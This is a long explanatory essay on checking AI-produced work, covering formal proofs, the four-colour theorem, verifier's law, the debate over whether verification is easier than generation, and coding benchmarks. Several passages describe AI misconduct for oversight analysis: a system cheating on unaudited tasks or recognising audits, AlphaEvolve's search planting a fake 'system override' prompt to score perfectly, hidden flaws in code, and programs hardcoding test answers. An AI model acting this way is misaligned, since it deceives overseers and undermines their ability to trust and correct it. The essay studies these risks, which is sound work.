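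De Moura suggests making a specification easier to get right by writing it as a slow, simple program. He wrote three lines that apply a function to every item in a tree of data, and asked an AI system for a more efficient version with a proof that both give the same results. It returned 70 lines of code and proof. He needed to understand only his own three lines, which are easy to test on examples. If they contain a mistake, the fast version will reproduce it, and the proof will still be valid.

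## What understanding adds to a verified result

A result can lack an explanation of why it holds even when its formal statement is the intended one, several kernels have accepted the proof, and nobody seriously doubts it. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about cases like this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem.

### The four-colour theorem

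According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would be the smallest. They showed that this smallest map would contain at least one of 1,834 patterns of neighbouring regions. For each pattern, a computer confirmed that four colours are enough for any map containing it, provided they are enough for every smaller map. So there can't be a smallest map that needs a fifth colour, which means that no map needs one.

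The computer calculation behind the four-colour theorem ran for more than a month, too long for anyone to follow step by step. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematics had become partly empirical, meaning that some of its knowledge rests on observation. Mathematics had usually been the standard example of *a priori* knowledge, which is justified by reasoning alone. Tymoczko argued that anyone who believes the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims, and that premise is about equipment, so reasoning alone can't establish it. He accepted that people know the theorem, but thought they know it in the way they know the result of an experiment.

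Duede and Davey disagree in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, building on a 1998 argument about memory by the philosopher Tyler Burge. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may need a lemma that she proved yesterday. She remembers proving it and carries on without testing her memory. Her paper contains no premise about how well her memory works, because the theorem rests on the reasoning she remembers, not on the fact that she remembers it. Her memory may be wrong, but she is entitled to rely on it until she discovers that it is, and then she has to withdraw the claim.

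Burge took the same view of Appel and Haken's program. It went through the cases as they would have by hand, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program *mathematically transparent*.

Language models and other trained networks are not transparent in this way, since nobody can say what method they follow. Duede and Davey imagine a network trained to recognise when four colours are enough. It has never made a mistake, and it classifies all 1,834 cases as needing no more than four colours. This would be good evidence for the theorem, but only the kind that a strong track record provides. They propose adding a second program, a transparent checker. If the network also writes out a full proof in small steps, the checker can go through it just as a person would. They argue that people then know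 the theorem a priori, even though the process that found the proof is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to read. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is close to the case they had in mind.

This explains well why a kernel deserves more trust than a model's claim, but it is less clear that it removes Tymoczko's premise. Most mathematicians who accept a Lean proof have never read a kernel, so the checker is not transparent to them, even if it is to someone else. The entitlement also lasts only while nobody has a reason to doubt the checker, and anyone who has heard about the kernel faults of 2026 has one. The natural answer is that several independent kernels are unlikely to fail together, but that is a claim about how reliable the equipment is.

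Both sides agree that people know the four colour theorem is true. They disagree about what kind of knowledge this is, and neither position explains why four colours are enough.

### Certainty and explanation

The Fields medallist William Thurston wrote in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof came from a desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics better, and proving theorems is one way to do that.

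Thurston had learned this partly from his own early success. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could absorb. Other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised students to stay away because he was leaving little to prove. He came to think that people had wanted a way of thinking about the subject more than the answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional shapes, he put much more effort into sharing that way of thinking.

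An easier theorem about maps illustrates the kind of proof he valued. Six colours are enough for any flat map, because every flat map has a region that borders at most five others. If we remove that region, the rest is a smaller flat map, so it has such a region too. We can keep removing regions this way until none are left, then put them back in reverse order, colouring each one as it returns. Each borders at most five regions already in place, so one of the six colours is always free.

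A reader who follows this argument knows which fact it depends on and can ask what happens when that fact changes. On a map drawn on the surface of a doughnut, some region always borders at most six others, so the same argument shows that seven colours are enough there. The 1,834 cases do not help with a doughnut, because Appel and Haken compiled them for flat maps.

In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof that usually went together. A *logical* proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use. In the past, nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas behind it, but AI systems have removed that constraint. De Toffoli and Duede say that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations has given mathematicians an answer, but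 that it isn't yet clear whether it has given them a solution.

They also accept that an idea people understand but can't be sure of can hold up a field, and they use Thurston as the example. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn argued that one of Thurston's great insights, which he had published without complete proofs, had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston wrote his essay in reply to them.

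### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration opposing the way AI companies were using mathematics. Its central claim, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding and insight. The medallists feared that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could ruin the conditions in which new ideas develop. More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Tao, one of the 25, regrets in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that the urgency left no time for wider consultation.

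OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 had Lean proofs. The other 419 had no such certificate, and mathematicians had not had time to read most of the arguments, so they could not yet be certain that those results were correct.

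Reactions to the release were bitter. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called it "a demonstration of power" in its *Statements* (2026). *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satirical post by the particle physicist Gambhir (2026), describes the manuscripts as obscure and barely readable facts that might be true. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wept so loudly that he woke his daughter after finding that the release had settled 16 problems he had worked on for years.

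Some of these complaints have little to do with understanding. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that OpenAI's outside advisers had warned against AI companies using private models for mathematical research because everyone else would fall behind, an objection that explaining the 722 papers well would not have answered.

Tao put the point about understanding most clearly in a lecture at Caltech three days after the release. His slides, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), describe a long era of "proof scarcity", when solving an open problem was rare and took great expertise, and a new era of "proof abundance". He says proofs are unusually easy for AI systems to practise on because a computer can check them and producing them requires no experiment. He adds that solving problems was always a proxy for other goals, and that it was a fairly accurate one only while proofs were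 scarce.

A solved problem used to be a decent partial check that somebody had learned something, because people learn a lot by finding a proof slowly. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* summarises Tao's earlier list of what they gain. They develop expertise, learn their way around the subject, notice new questions and record which approaches fail. The check stopped working when a search could solve the problem without anyone learning these things, just as AlphaEvolve's leaky scorers failed when its search found ways to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

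### Can the explanation come later?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that understanding is the true value of mathematics, but points out that people have long accepted proofs that no individual can fully grasp, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages by many authors. He writes that it may take a whole village of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system has produced, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a fault.

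Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who promotes formal proof, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that some papers have twenty authors who each understand only their own part. He adds that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem upset people but is now in textbooks.

A verified result is also useful immediately. Mathematicians have published many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and a correct proof of the hypothesis would establish the conclusions of all of them, even if nobody had read the proof.

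Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, is also hopeful, although he agrees with the medallists that when AI solves a problem, understanding does not necessarily follow. His advice includes choosing harder problems and thinking about bigger questions. He says that AI solutions so far have combined existing techniques and that mathematicians still decide what is worth asking. A reporter who interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* found many of them optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future. The interviews were in July, before the Navier–Stokes announcement and the October release.

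The history of the four-colour theorem only partly supports the optimists. Mathematicians produced a simpler proof in 1997 and a formally verified one in 2005, but both still needed a computer. They have become more certain that the theorem is true, but no one has found a proof that a person can check unaided.

On a smaller scale, an explanation can come quickly. In AI fails' *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes an open problem he posed in 2015 that had never been solved. In 2026 a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ran for nearly an hour and produced a proof of more than seven pages on the first try. O'Donnell doesn't work on that kind of problem, but even the computer scientist, who does, couldn't see the idea behind the proof or keep all its notation in his head.

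Both men asked the AI system to look for mistakes, and it found none. Nobody had put the proof into Lean, so this was weaker evidence than a check by Lean's kernel, but he believed the result. He decided that proving it himself would be easier than understanding the AI's proof. His proof is two pages long and proves a slightly stronger result.

The AI's result helped him by showing which way the answer went. His replacement proof also depended on years spent proving related theorems, and he wonders whether he would have put in those years if he could have pressed a button and waited an hour. Working on this one proof made him fall behind on other things. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Tao had not found time to read roughly a dozen of the new results in his own area. An explanation can follow a checked result, but writing one takes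 expert time, which is now scarcer than proofs.

### What an overseer gains

Mathematicians value understanding for its own sake. Someone who supervises an AI system might care only whether its work is safe to rely on, but understanding matters to that person too, as an invented example shows.

A town needs 100 megawatts of power. A distant power station can supply all of it through a single transmission line at 30 euros per megawatt-hour, and a local station charges 50. An AI system asked to find the cheapest schedule proposes taking everything from the distant station, for 3,000 euros an hour. The certificate is that no megawatt-hour costs less than 30 euros, so no schedule can cost less than 100 × 30 = 3,000 euros an hour.

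The check is exact, and the schedule really is the cheapest. But if the line fails, the whole town loses power until the local station has started up. The specification covers only normal operation, but anyone who understands that the schedule is cheap because it leaves the local station switched off can predict the blackout. They will probably also notice that the question was wrong, because the town wanted cheap power that survives a broken line. Running the local station at 40 megawatts would cost 800 euros an hour more and keep 40% of the supply going if the line failed. On a real grid with thousands of lines, there may be nobody who can see what the low cost depends on.

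Understanding a proof can give the same kind of warning in mathematics. The kernel accepts the four-line proof of the faulty Erdős–Straus statement without any sign of a problem, but a reader who sees that the proof works by rounding every fraction down to zero knows immediately that it doesn't prove the conjecture.

Understanding a result also lets people change it. An engineer can reuse a verified component without knowing how it works, just as a mathematician can cite a certified theorem. But if the requirements change slightly, someone who knows why the component works can often adapt it, as the proof that six colours are enough for any flat map can be adapted to maps on a doughnut. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to ask the AI system for a new component and check it from the beginning.

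### Results that act

The power schedule and the Riemann proof have both passed exact checks, but the check shows less about the schedule, which matters for oversight. If a theorem's statement is the intended one and its proof is valid, the theorem is correct regardless of the weather, how people behave or whether a cable breaks. Unlike a theorem by itself, a schedule, program, drug or chip has effects in the world, and its specification describes only some of them. Passing the check therefore shows only that the design meets the conditions somebody thought to write down.

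Tao drew nearly this distinction in a talk at a summit in Los Angeles on 16 October. ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来* reports that he considers the risk in pure mathematics fairly manageable, because formal tools can check proofs. He worries more about power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design. In these fields, an AI system's solution may be correct within the mathematical model but not meet the real need, or it may exploit a gap in the model. People who have left the thinking to AI won't notice.

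Spectre, a family of attacks on most modern processors that researchers disclosed in 2018, is an example that involved no AI. The processors gave the right results, but to save time they predicted which instructions would come next and carried some out early. This left traces that affected how long later steps took, so a malicious program could measure those times and work out secret data. The processors' official descriptions covered what instructions compute but mostly not how long they take.

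According to e15, the start-ups Axiom and Harmonic plan to use mathematical proofs to verify products such as chip designs or financial transactions automatically, and investors value each company at well over a billion dollars. Such proofs are worth having. Intel turned to them after a faulty processor cost it half a billion dollars in 1994. But e15 also warns that if an engineer writes the wrong specification, the proof can be flawless and the system still won't work.

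The two kinds of result are not always easy to tell apart. The Riemann proof is inert as mathematics, but its Lean source files can run programs, and an exact scheme for multiplying matrices can accumulate errors when a program applies it to rounded numbers. People can also act on a theorem. Live Science mentions the open question of whether every problem with an easily checked solution is also easy to solve. A proof that the answer is yes might compromise most current encryption. Checking the proof would not prevent that harm, because the harm would come from the theorem being true.

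### What a pass shows about the producer

Freivalds' test works whether or not the supplier of the matrix is trustworthy, so a pass is evidence about the output and not about the supplier's aims. This matters for AI because people will be tempted to give a system with an excellent record of verified work more freedom on tasks that nobody can verify.

Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey deny that people gain mathematical knowledge from the genius's word alone, but they accept that a strong enough track record gives good grounds for believing the genius's next claim. By the same reasoning, an AI system that has produced a thousand correct proofs seems to have earned some trust.

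Nobody produces a correct proof of a hard theorem by accident, so a verified proof is evidence of what the AI system that produced it can do. A record of verified results can also show reliability. Suppose a system submits 1,000 proofs, with nobody picking out the good ones, and all are correct. A system that gets 0.3% of its proofs wrong would manage this only about 5% of the time, so the true error rate on similar problems is probably lower.

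Published results rarely meet that condition. Kiến Thức reports that OpenAI tried some 4,000 problems and succeeded on about 9% of them. After an exact checker has removed the failures, all the published proofs are correct, so readers can't tell from them whether the system reported failure on the other problems or confidently gave wrong proofs.

A system's aims are harder to infer than its reliability. One system might aim to give its users correct proofs, while another aims only for a high score and will cheat whenever it can get away with it. If cheating never gets past the checker, both do best by submitting correct proofs. Both are then equally likely to pass, so we can't tell them apart however many times they pass.

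The record is informative when it covers tasks where the system could have gained by cheating. Suppose the second system, if it cheats, does so on one in a hundred of the tasks it expects nobody to check, and an auditor secretly checks 300 of those tasks and finds nothing wrong. A cheating system would pass this audit about 5% of the time, and an honest one would always pass. The audit therefore raises the odds of honesty over cheating about twentyfold. If the system can recognise an audit, that factor shrinks towards one. So Burge's genius offers a partial reply. A record can be evidence about aims, but it has to come from occasions when the producer could have cheated and didn't expect to be caught. A checker that everyone knows about provides few such occasions.

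Examining how a result works can reveal more than counting the tests it passes. AlphaEvolve's search put a fake "system override" into a prompt. The prompt earned a perfect score, and people recognised the trick only when they read it. The mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code is a milder case. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI explained that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch could have arisen without any intent to mislead, but it is worth remembering when a similar system describes work that has no certificate.

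For an inert result, people can often ignore the producer's aims. Two matrices have only one correct product, so the test will catch a hostile supplier who returns anything else. Most tasks leave the producer more choice. If the town had asked for any schedule that cost at most 4,000 euros an hour, the local station could have run at anything from 0 to 50 megawatts, and the checker would have accepted any of those schedules. The producer's choice would have decided how much of the town kept its power when the line failed.

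## What makes a task cheap to check

One line of arithmetic was enough to check the town's power schedule. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), an essay that compares the effort of checking a solution with the effort of finding one.

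A Sudoku puzzle takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei also counts websites among the easy cases, because a site like Instagram takes engineers years to code, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. This quick check covers only what a visitor can see, so it would miss a problem such as leaked passwords.

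Preparation can reduce the work of checking. Wei mentions the answer key to a mathematics competition and the test cases that come with a programming exercise. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis serves the same purpose on a larger scale. Experts wrote and examined it once, and a computer can now test any proposed proof against it.

### Verifier's law

Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that it makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more often. A checker can supply the score. According to Wei, training works best under five conditions:

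1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, which he calls objective truth.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The score closely tracks the real quality of the solution, which he calls low noise.
5. The score ranks solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei thinks AlphaEvolve's problems can meet all five conditions. One of them asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, a computer can check thousands of arrangements quickly, and any two valid arrangements can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. The search for a matrix multiplication scheme fits the fifth condition less well, because the number of multiplications falls only in whole steps and a search gets no credit for nearly reaching 48. That is one reason it helped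 to also score the share of random starting points that succeeded.

Proof checking meets the first four conditions, though the Riemann proof took minutes to check rather than seconds. It fails the fifth, because Lean rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. Wei's remedy is to average over many problems, so that a system that proves 312 of 1,000 theorems scores higher than one that proves 305. This helps with training, but not with the search for a single proof, where every attempt scores zero until one succeeds. A searcher can split the theorem into lemmas and count how many are proved, but the last lemma may contain nearly all the difficulty.

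Wei's main evidence for the law is that most benchmarks, the standard problem sets for comparing AI systems, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also observes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. Few such benchmarks therefore exist for comparison, so the record provides little evidence about the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, raises a similar problem with the research group METR's well-known chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete. The chart relies on self-contained tasks that are easy to verify, whereas in a real workplace the goal may change halfway through and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

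How easily a task can be checked can also depend on which model attempts it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest models did so badly that their answers contained nothing worth marking, so anyone trying to build a check for them might have concluded that the task couldn't be verified.

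The five conditions describe what makes training efficient, but someone who relies on a result needs more than that. For example, casting out nines has fairly low noise, since it catches about eight in nine random errors in a multiplication, but it never catches someone who swaps two digits on purpose. Fast, scalable checking helps a search find such flaws, as AlphaEvolve did. For oversight, the score has to track quality even among solutions that a search or a dishonest producer has picked because they score well.

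### Ways of being hard to check

More time or money makes some hard tasks checkable, but not others. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes tasks where checking takes almost as much work as doing the task. To be sure that a translation is right, a person more or less has to translate the text. Another example is finding one number in a particular table in each of a million badly organised PDF files. If a person needs two minutes to check a file, checking them all takes about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. Checking 500 files at random takes about two days and gives a good estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't show which of the remaining answers are wrong.

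The diet takes a long time to check because nobody can speed up the illnesses it might prevent. Sometimes the outcome happens only once. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* recounts that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the example of a mission to Mars when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about AI progress. It is clear whether the spacecraft lands, but one landing is weak evidence that the plan was good, because a plan with a 20% chance of failure would usually succeed too.

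Amodei's other examples of tasks that are hard to verify were writing a novel and making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. A laboratory can test whether a gene edit worked, although it may take years to learn how much the discovery matters. A novel has no such test, and spending more money wouldn't produce one. A publisher could count sales, which would satisfy Wei's first condition, but that would answer a different question from whether the novel is good.

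*Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether a clear goal has been met. If a manager asks for a better website without saying whether that means more sales or fewer complaints, a reviewer can't judge the result. Once the manager decides, the task may be easy to check. A novel can remain hard to evaluate even when the goal is clear, because two readers can each know exactly what they like and still disagree.

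Some tasks have a clear test that is too dangerous to run. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses such cases. (*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems act as people intend.) For example, giving an AI system control of a power grid would show whether it would abuse that control, but if it did, people would find out too late to prevent the harm.

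Errors that a check misses are usually found later, through further research or because something stops working. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment research cannot safely rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake. It adds that the safety of very capable systems may come to depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all. A formal proof would avoid this problem if "safe" had an agreed formal definition.

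How easy a task is to check also depends on the people involved. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths* lists features that make academic fields easy to judge. Many resemble Wei's, such as fast feedback and easy measurement, but it also includes sources with little reason to deceive researchers, and researchers and funders with little desire to believe a particular answer. It also claims that in both academia and management, more important tasks tend to be harder to judge. If that is true of AI's work as well, good checkers will be most common for tasks where mistakes do the least harm.

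### The laboratory as a checker

Laboratory results are harder to check than mathematics but easier to check than the effects of a diet. An experiment can settle a question without anyone understanding the answer, but it takes time and materials. In 2025 the American start-up Chai Discovery reported a test of Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies, which are proteins that attach to particular molecules. The company chose 52 target molecules, made at most 20 designs for each, and went from design to laboratory results in under two weeks. About 16% of the designs attached to their targets, and half of the targets had at least one design that did.

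These figures come from the company. If every design had the same independent 16% chance of working, 20 attempts would produce at least one success for about 97% of targets, and 10 attempts would do so for more than 80%. Only half the targets had a success, so the success rate must have varied widely between targets. Someone with a new target can't assume that about one design in six will work, and has to run the experiment.

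The test meets some of Wei's conditions better than a proof does:

| Condition | Proof in Lean | Packing hexagons | Antibody that attaches to its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, once the statement is fixed | Yes | Yes, for attachment alone |
| Speed | Usually seconds, minutes for the largest | Less than a second | Under two weeks, including design |
| Scale | As many as the computers allow | As many as the computers allow | About a thousand in Chai's test |
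| Low noise | Very low | Very low with careful arithmetic | Some measurement error |
| Graded score | No | Yes | Yes, the strength of attachment |

Speed and scale make the biggest difference. A single computer that takes one second per check can test 1.2 million candidates in two weeks, while Chai tested about a thousand at most. A laboratory therefore needs a generator that is right fairly often. Chai said its success rate was over 100 times that of earlier computational methods, which puts the earlier rate at around 0.1%. If the laboratory test wrongly passed 1% of the designs that don't attach, about 95% of passes would be genuine at Chai's 16% success rate, compared with the 9% worked out earlier for a success rate of 0.1%.

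A bad design can also pass an experiment. A protein that sticks to almost everything will stick to the target too, so laboratories test designs against unrelated molecules as well. Besides attaching to its target, a drug must have a useful effect in the body without doing too much harm, which researchers test in clinical trials that take years. Drug developers therefore run a series of checks, each slower than the last and closer to what patients need.

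### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking work were generally easier than doing it, people could supervise AI systems that do better work than they can. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made this argument in late 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted to build an AI system to do alignment research while people judged its work and discarded whatever they couldn't judge rigorously.

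Leike sees the same pattern in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare smartphones that they could never build. He also estimates that a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Even so, separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the top-rated papers 94% of the time.

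The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the usual share at such conferences, would still agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. As Leike says, the reviewers do pick up something real, but their agreement doesn't show that they are right. He claims only that judging whether a paper will get into NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

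Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't measure what is in the pills, and the market is often full of poor ones. An AI system might write training code that hides a flaw in how it picks random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If the code might be dangerous, the reviewer can't safely run it, and Leike accepts that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

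The alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking an answer is, as a general principle, easier than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he traces the idea to the distinction in computer science between *P* and *NP*, which Leike also cites. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check that quickly.

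For the crowd from the first section, splitting people into two teams with no dislikes inside either team is in P. Splitting them into three such teams is in NP, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every crowd. There are about 5 × 10^47 ways to assign 100 people to three teams, but the organiser can check a proposed split by looking at no more than 4,950 pairs. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

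Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ says only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. He calls this a rather less impressive claim. NP also guarantees easy checking only for yes answers. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would work for every crowd that can't be split into three teams, as the odd ring does for two teams. A claim that software has no security holes has the same form, because it concerns every possible input.

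The analogy to P and NP doesn't extend to vaguely stated tasks. "Is this a good research plan?" is in neither P nor NP until somebody writes down a rule that a program could apply to any plan. Even for precise problems, the theory describes how effort grows with the size of the question, so it can't show whether 12 hours is enough to review a particular paper.

Wentworth's example is writing a program that stops, which is easier to do than to check. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no checker can determine for every program whether it stops. A commenter on the post replied that the person who asks for the work can reject unclear cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller one. Similarly, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

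Another commenter said the producer should supply a proof along with the program. Such a proof is a certificate, and certificates also help with another example from the thread. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product may find it practically impossible to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is easy if the producer also supplies the factors.

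These replies work well against careless or unhelpful producers. Wentworth answers that the producer may be an adversary, looking for cases that fool the reviewer as well as the checker. Reviewers can send back a program that looks unclear, but they won't send back one that looks obviously safe, even if it has a hidden flaw. He also thinks that everyday experience misleads people, because they mostly delegate work that is easy to check. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers needn't catch every error, and he expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. His critic replied that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either.

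The best reply in the thread is that the reviewer won't have to search alone, because another AI system could point out problems. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once someone points it out. Leike makes the same argument in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. As evidence, the commenter mentions a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. Laypeople can recognise the tricks in some entries fairly quickly after someone explains them.

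Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. His critic replied that software allows a direct test, because someone who claims to have found a hole but can't get anyone to follow the explanation can prove it by breaking into the program. This makes the disagreement partly empirical, but only for flaws that people can safely demonstrate. Nobody can demonstrate this way that an AI system would misuse power it doesn't yet have.

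Another participant noticed a gap in the plan. A system that points out flaws helps a programmer fix them one at a time, but eventually it reports that it can't find any more. The programmer then has to decide whether the code is sound or the system has missed or withheld a flaw. The claim that no flaws remain is as hard to check as the original claim.

Wentworth's argument shows that we can't assume every task is easier to check than to do. His critics show that checking is often easier when the reviewer can refuse unclear work, demand certificates and test reported flaws. How much that helps depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pieces of AI-written code contain a hidden flaw and that reviewers catch 90% of flaws. On average, they miss one. A company can tolerate that if the flaw breaks a web page, but catching the other nine does little good if the missed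 one lets an AI system disable people's means of controlling it.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests starting with the kinds of alignment research that experiments and formal methods can check. People could then use a great deal of that work to help automate the more conceptual research, which neither can check.

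## Software and agent tasks, where tests cover part of the job

Programmers usually have a test suite, which runs the software on chosen inputs, rather than a formal specification like the one behind the Lean version of zlib. A test suite often runs in minutes without human help, so AI developers use test suites to score coding systems and to train them. Several groups have measured how much of the job these tests don't cover.

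### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a restaurant wants a function that splits a bill, in cents, equally among the people at a table. A programmer writes three tests. A bill of 900 cents for 3 people should give 300 each, 1000 cents for 4 should give 250 each, and 500 cents for one person should give 500. An AI system returns this:

```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    return [cents // people] * people
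```

The operator `//` divides and drops the remainder, like Lean's division of natural numbers. All three tests pass because every bill in them divides evenly. But when three people share a bill of 1000 cents, the function charges each of them 333, and the restaurant is a cent short.

A much worse program would also pass if it stored the three expected answers in a table and charged everybody nothing for any other bill. The programmer couldn't distinguish either program from a correct one using the test report alone.

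Tests can also reject correct work. Suppose the programmer notices the missing cent and adds a test that requires 1000 cents split among 3 people to give 334, 333 and 333. A program that adds the extra cent to the last share returns 333, 333 and 334, and fails. The restaurant would accept either order, and nobody told the system which one the test required.

### What reviewers make of code that passes

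In open-source software, anyone can propose a change, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. They consider whether the code works, as well as its documentation, its style and whether other people will be able to maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares this kind of review with tests on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent, a program that lets a language model work through a task by running commands, attempted them using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without seeing the tests. It passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

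Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that repairing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken. Four changes are too few to say much about how often such problems occur, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

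METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed it. METR paid four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who or what wrote each one.

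METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows that human review is noisy too. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate, for example, became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

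Some changes were refused only for style. Others broke other parts of the project or did not solve the reported problem. A project that merged every change that passed the tests would therefore have taken in about as many unacceptable changes as acceptable ones, though many of the unacceptable ones would have been untidy rather than broken.

METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise a change after maintainers object. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly over time than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference shrinks when only the leading model of each period is counted.

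### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, but later found that many faults remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

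The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that required details of one particular solution. In one, a user had asked for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description left out. One of these problems came from a change that fixed three separate faults. Its description mentions only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

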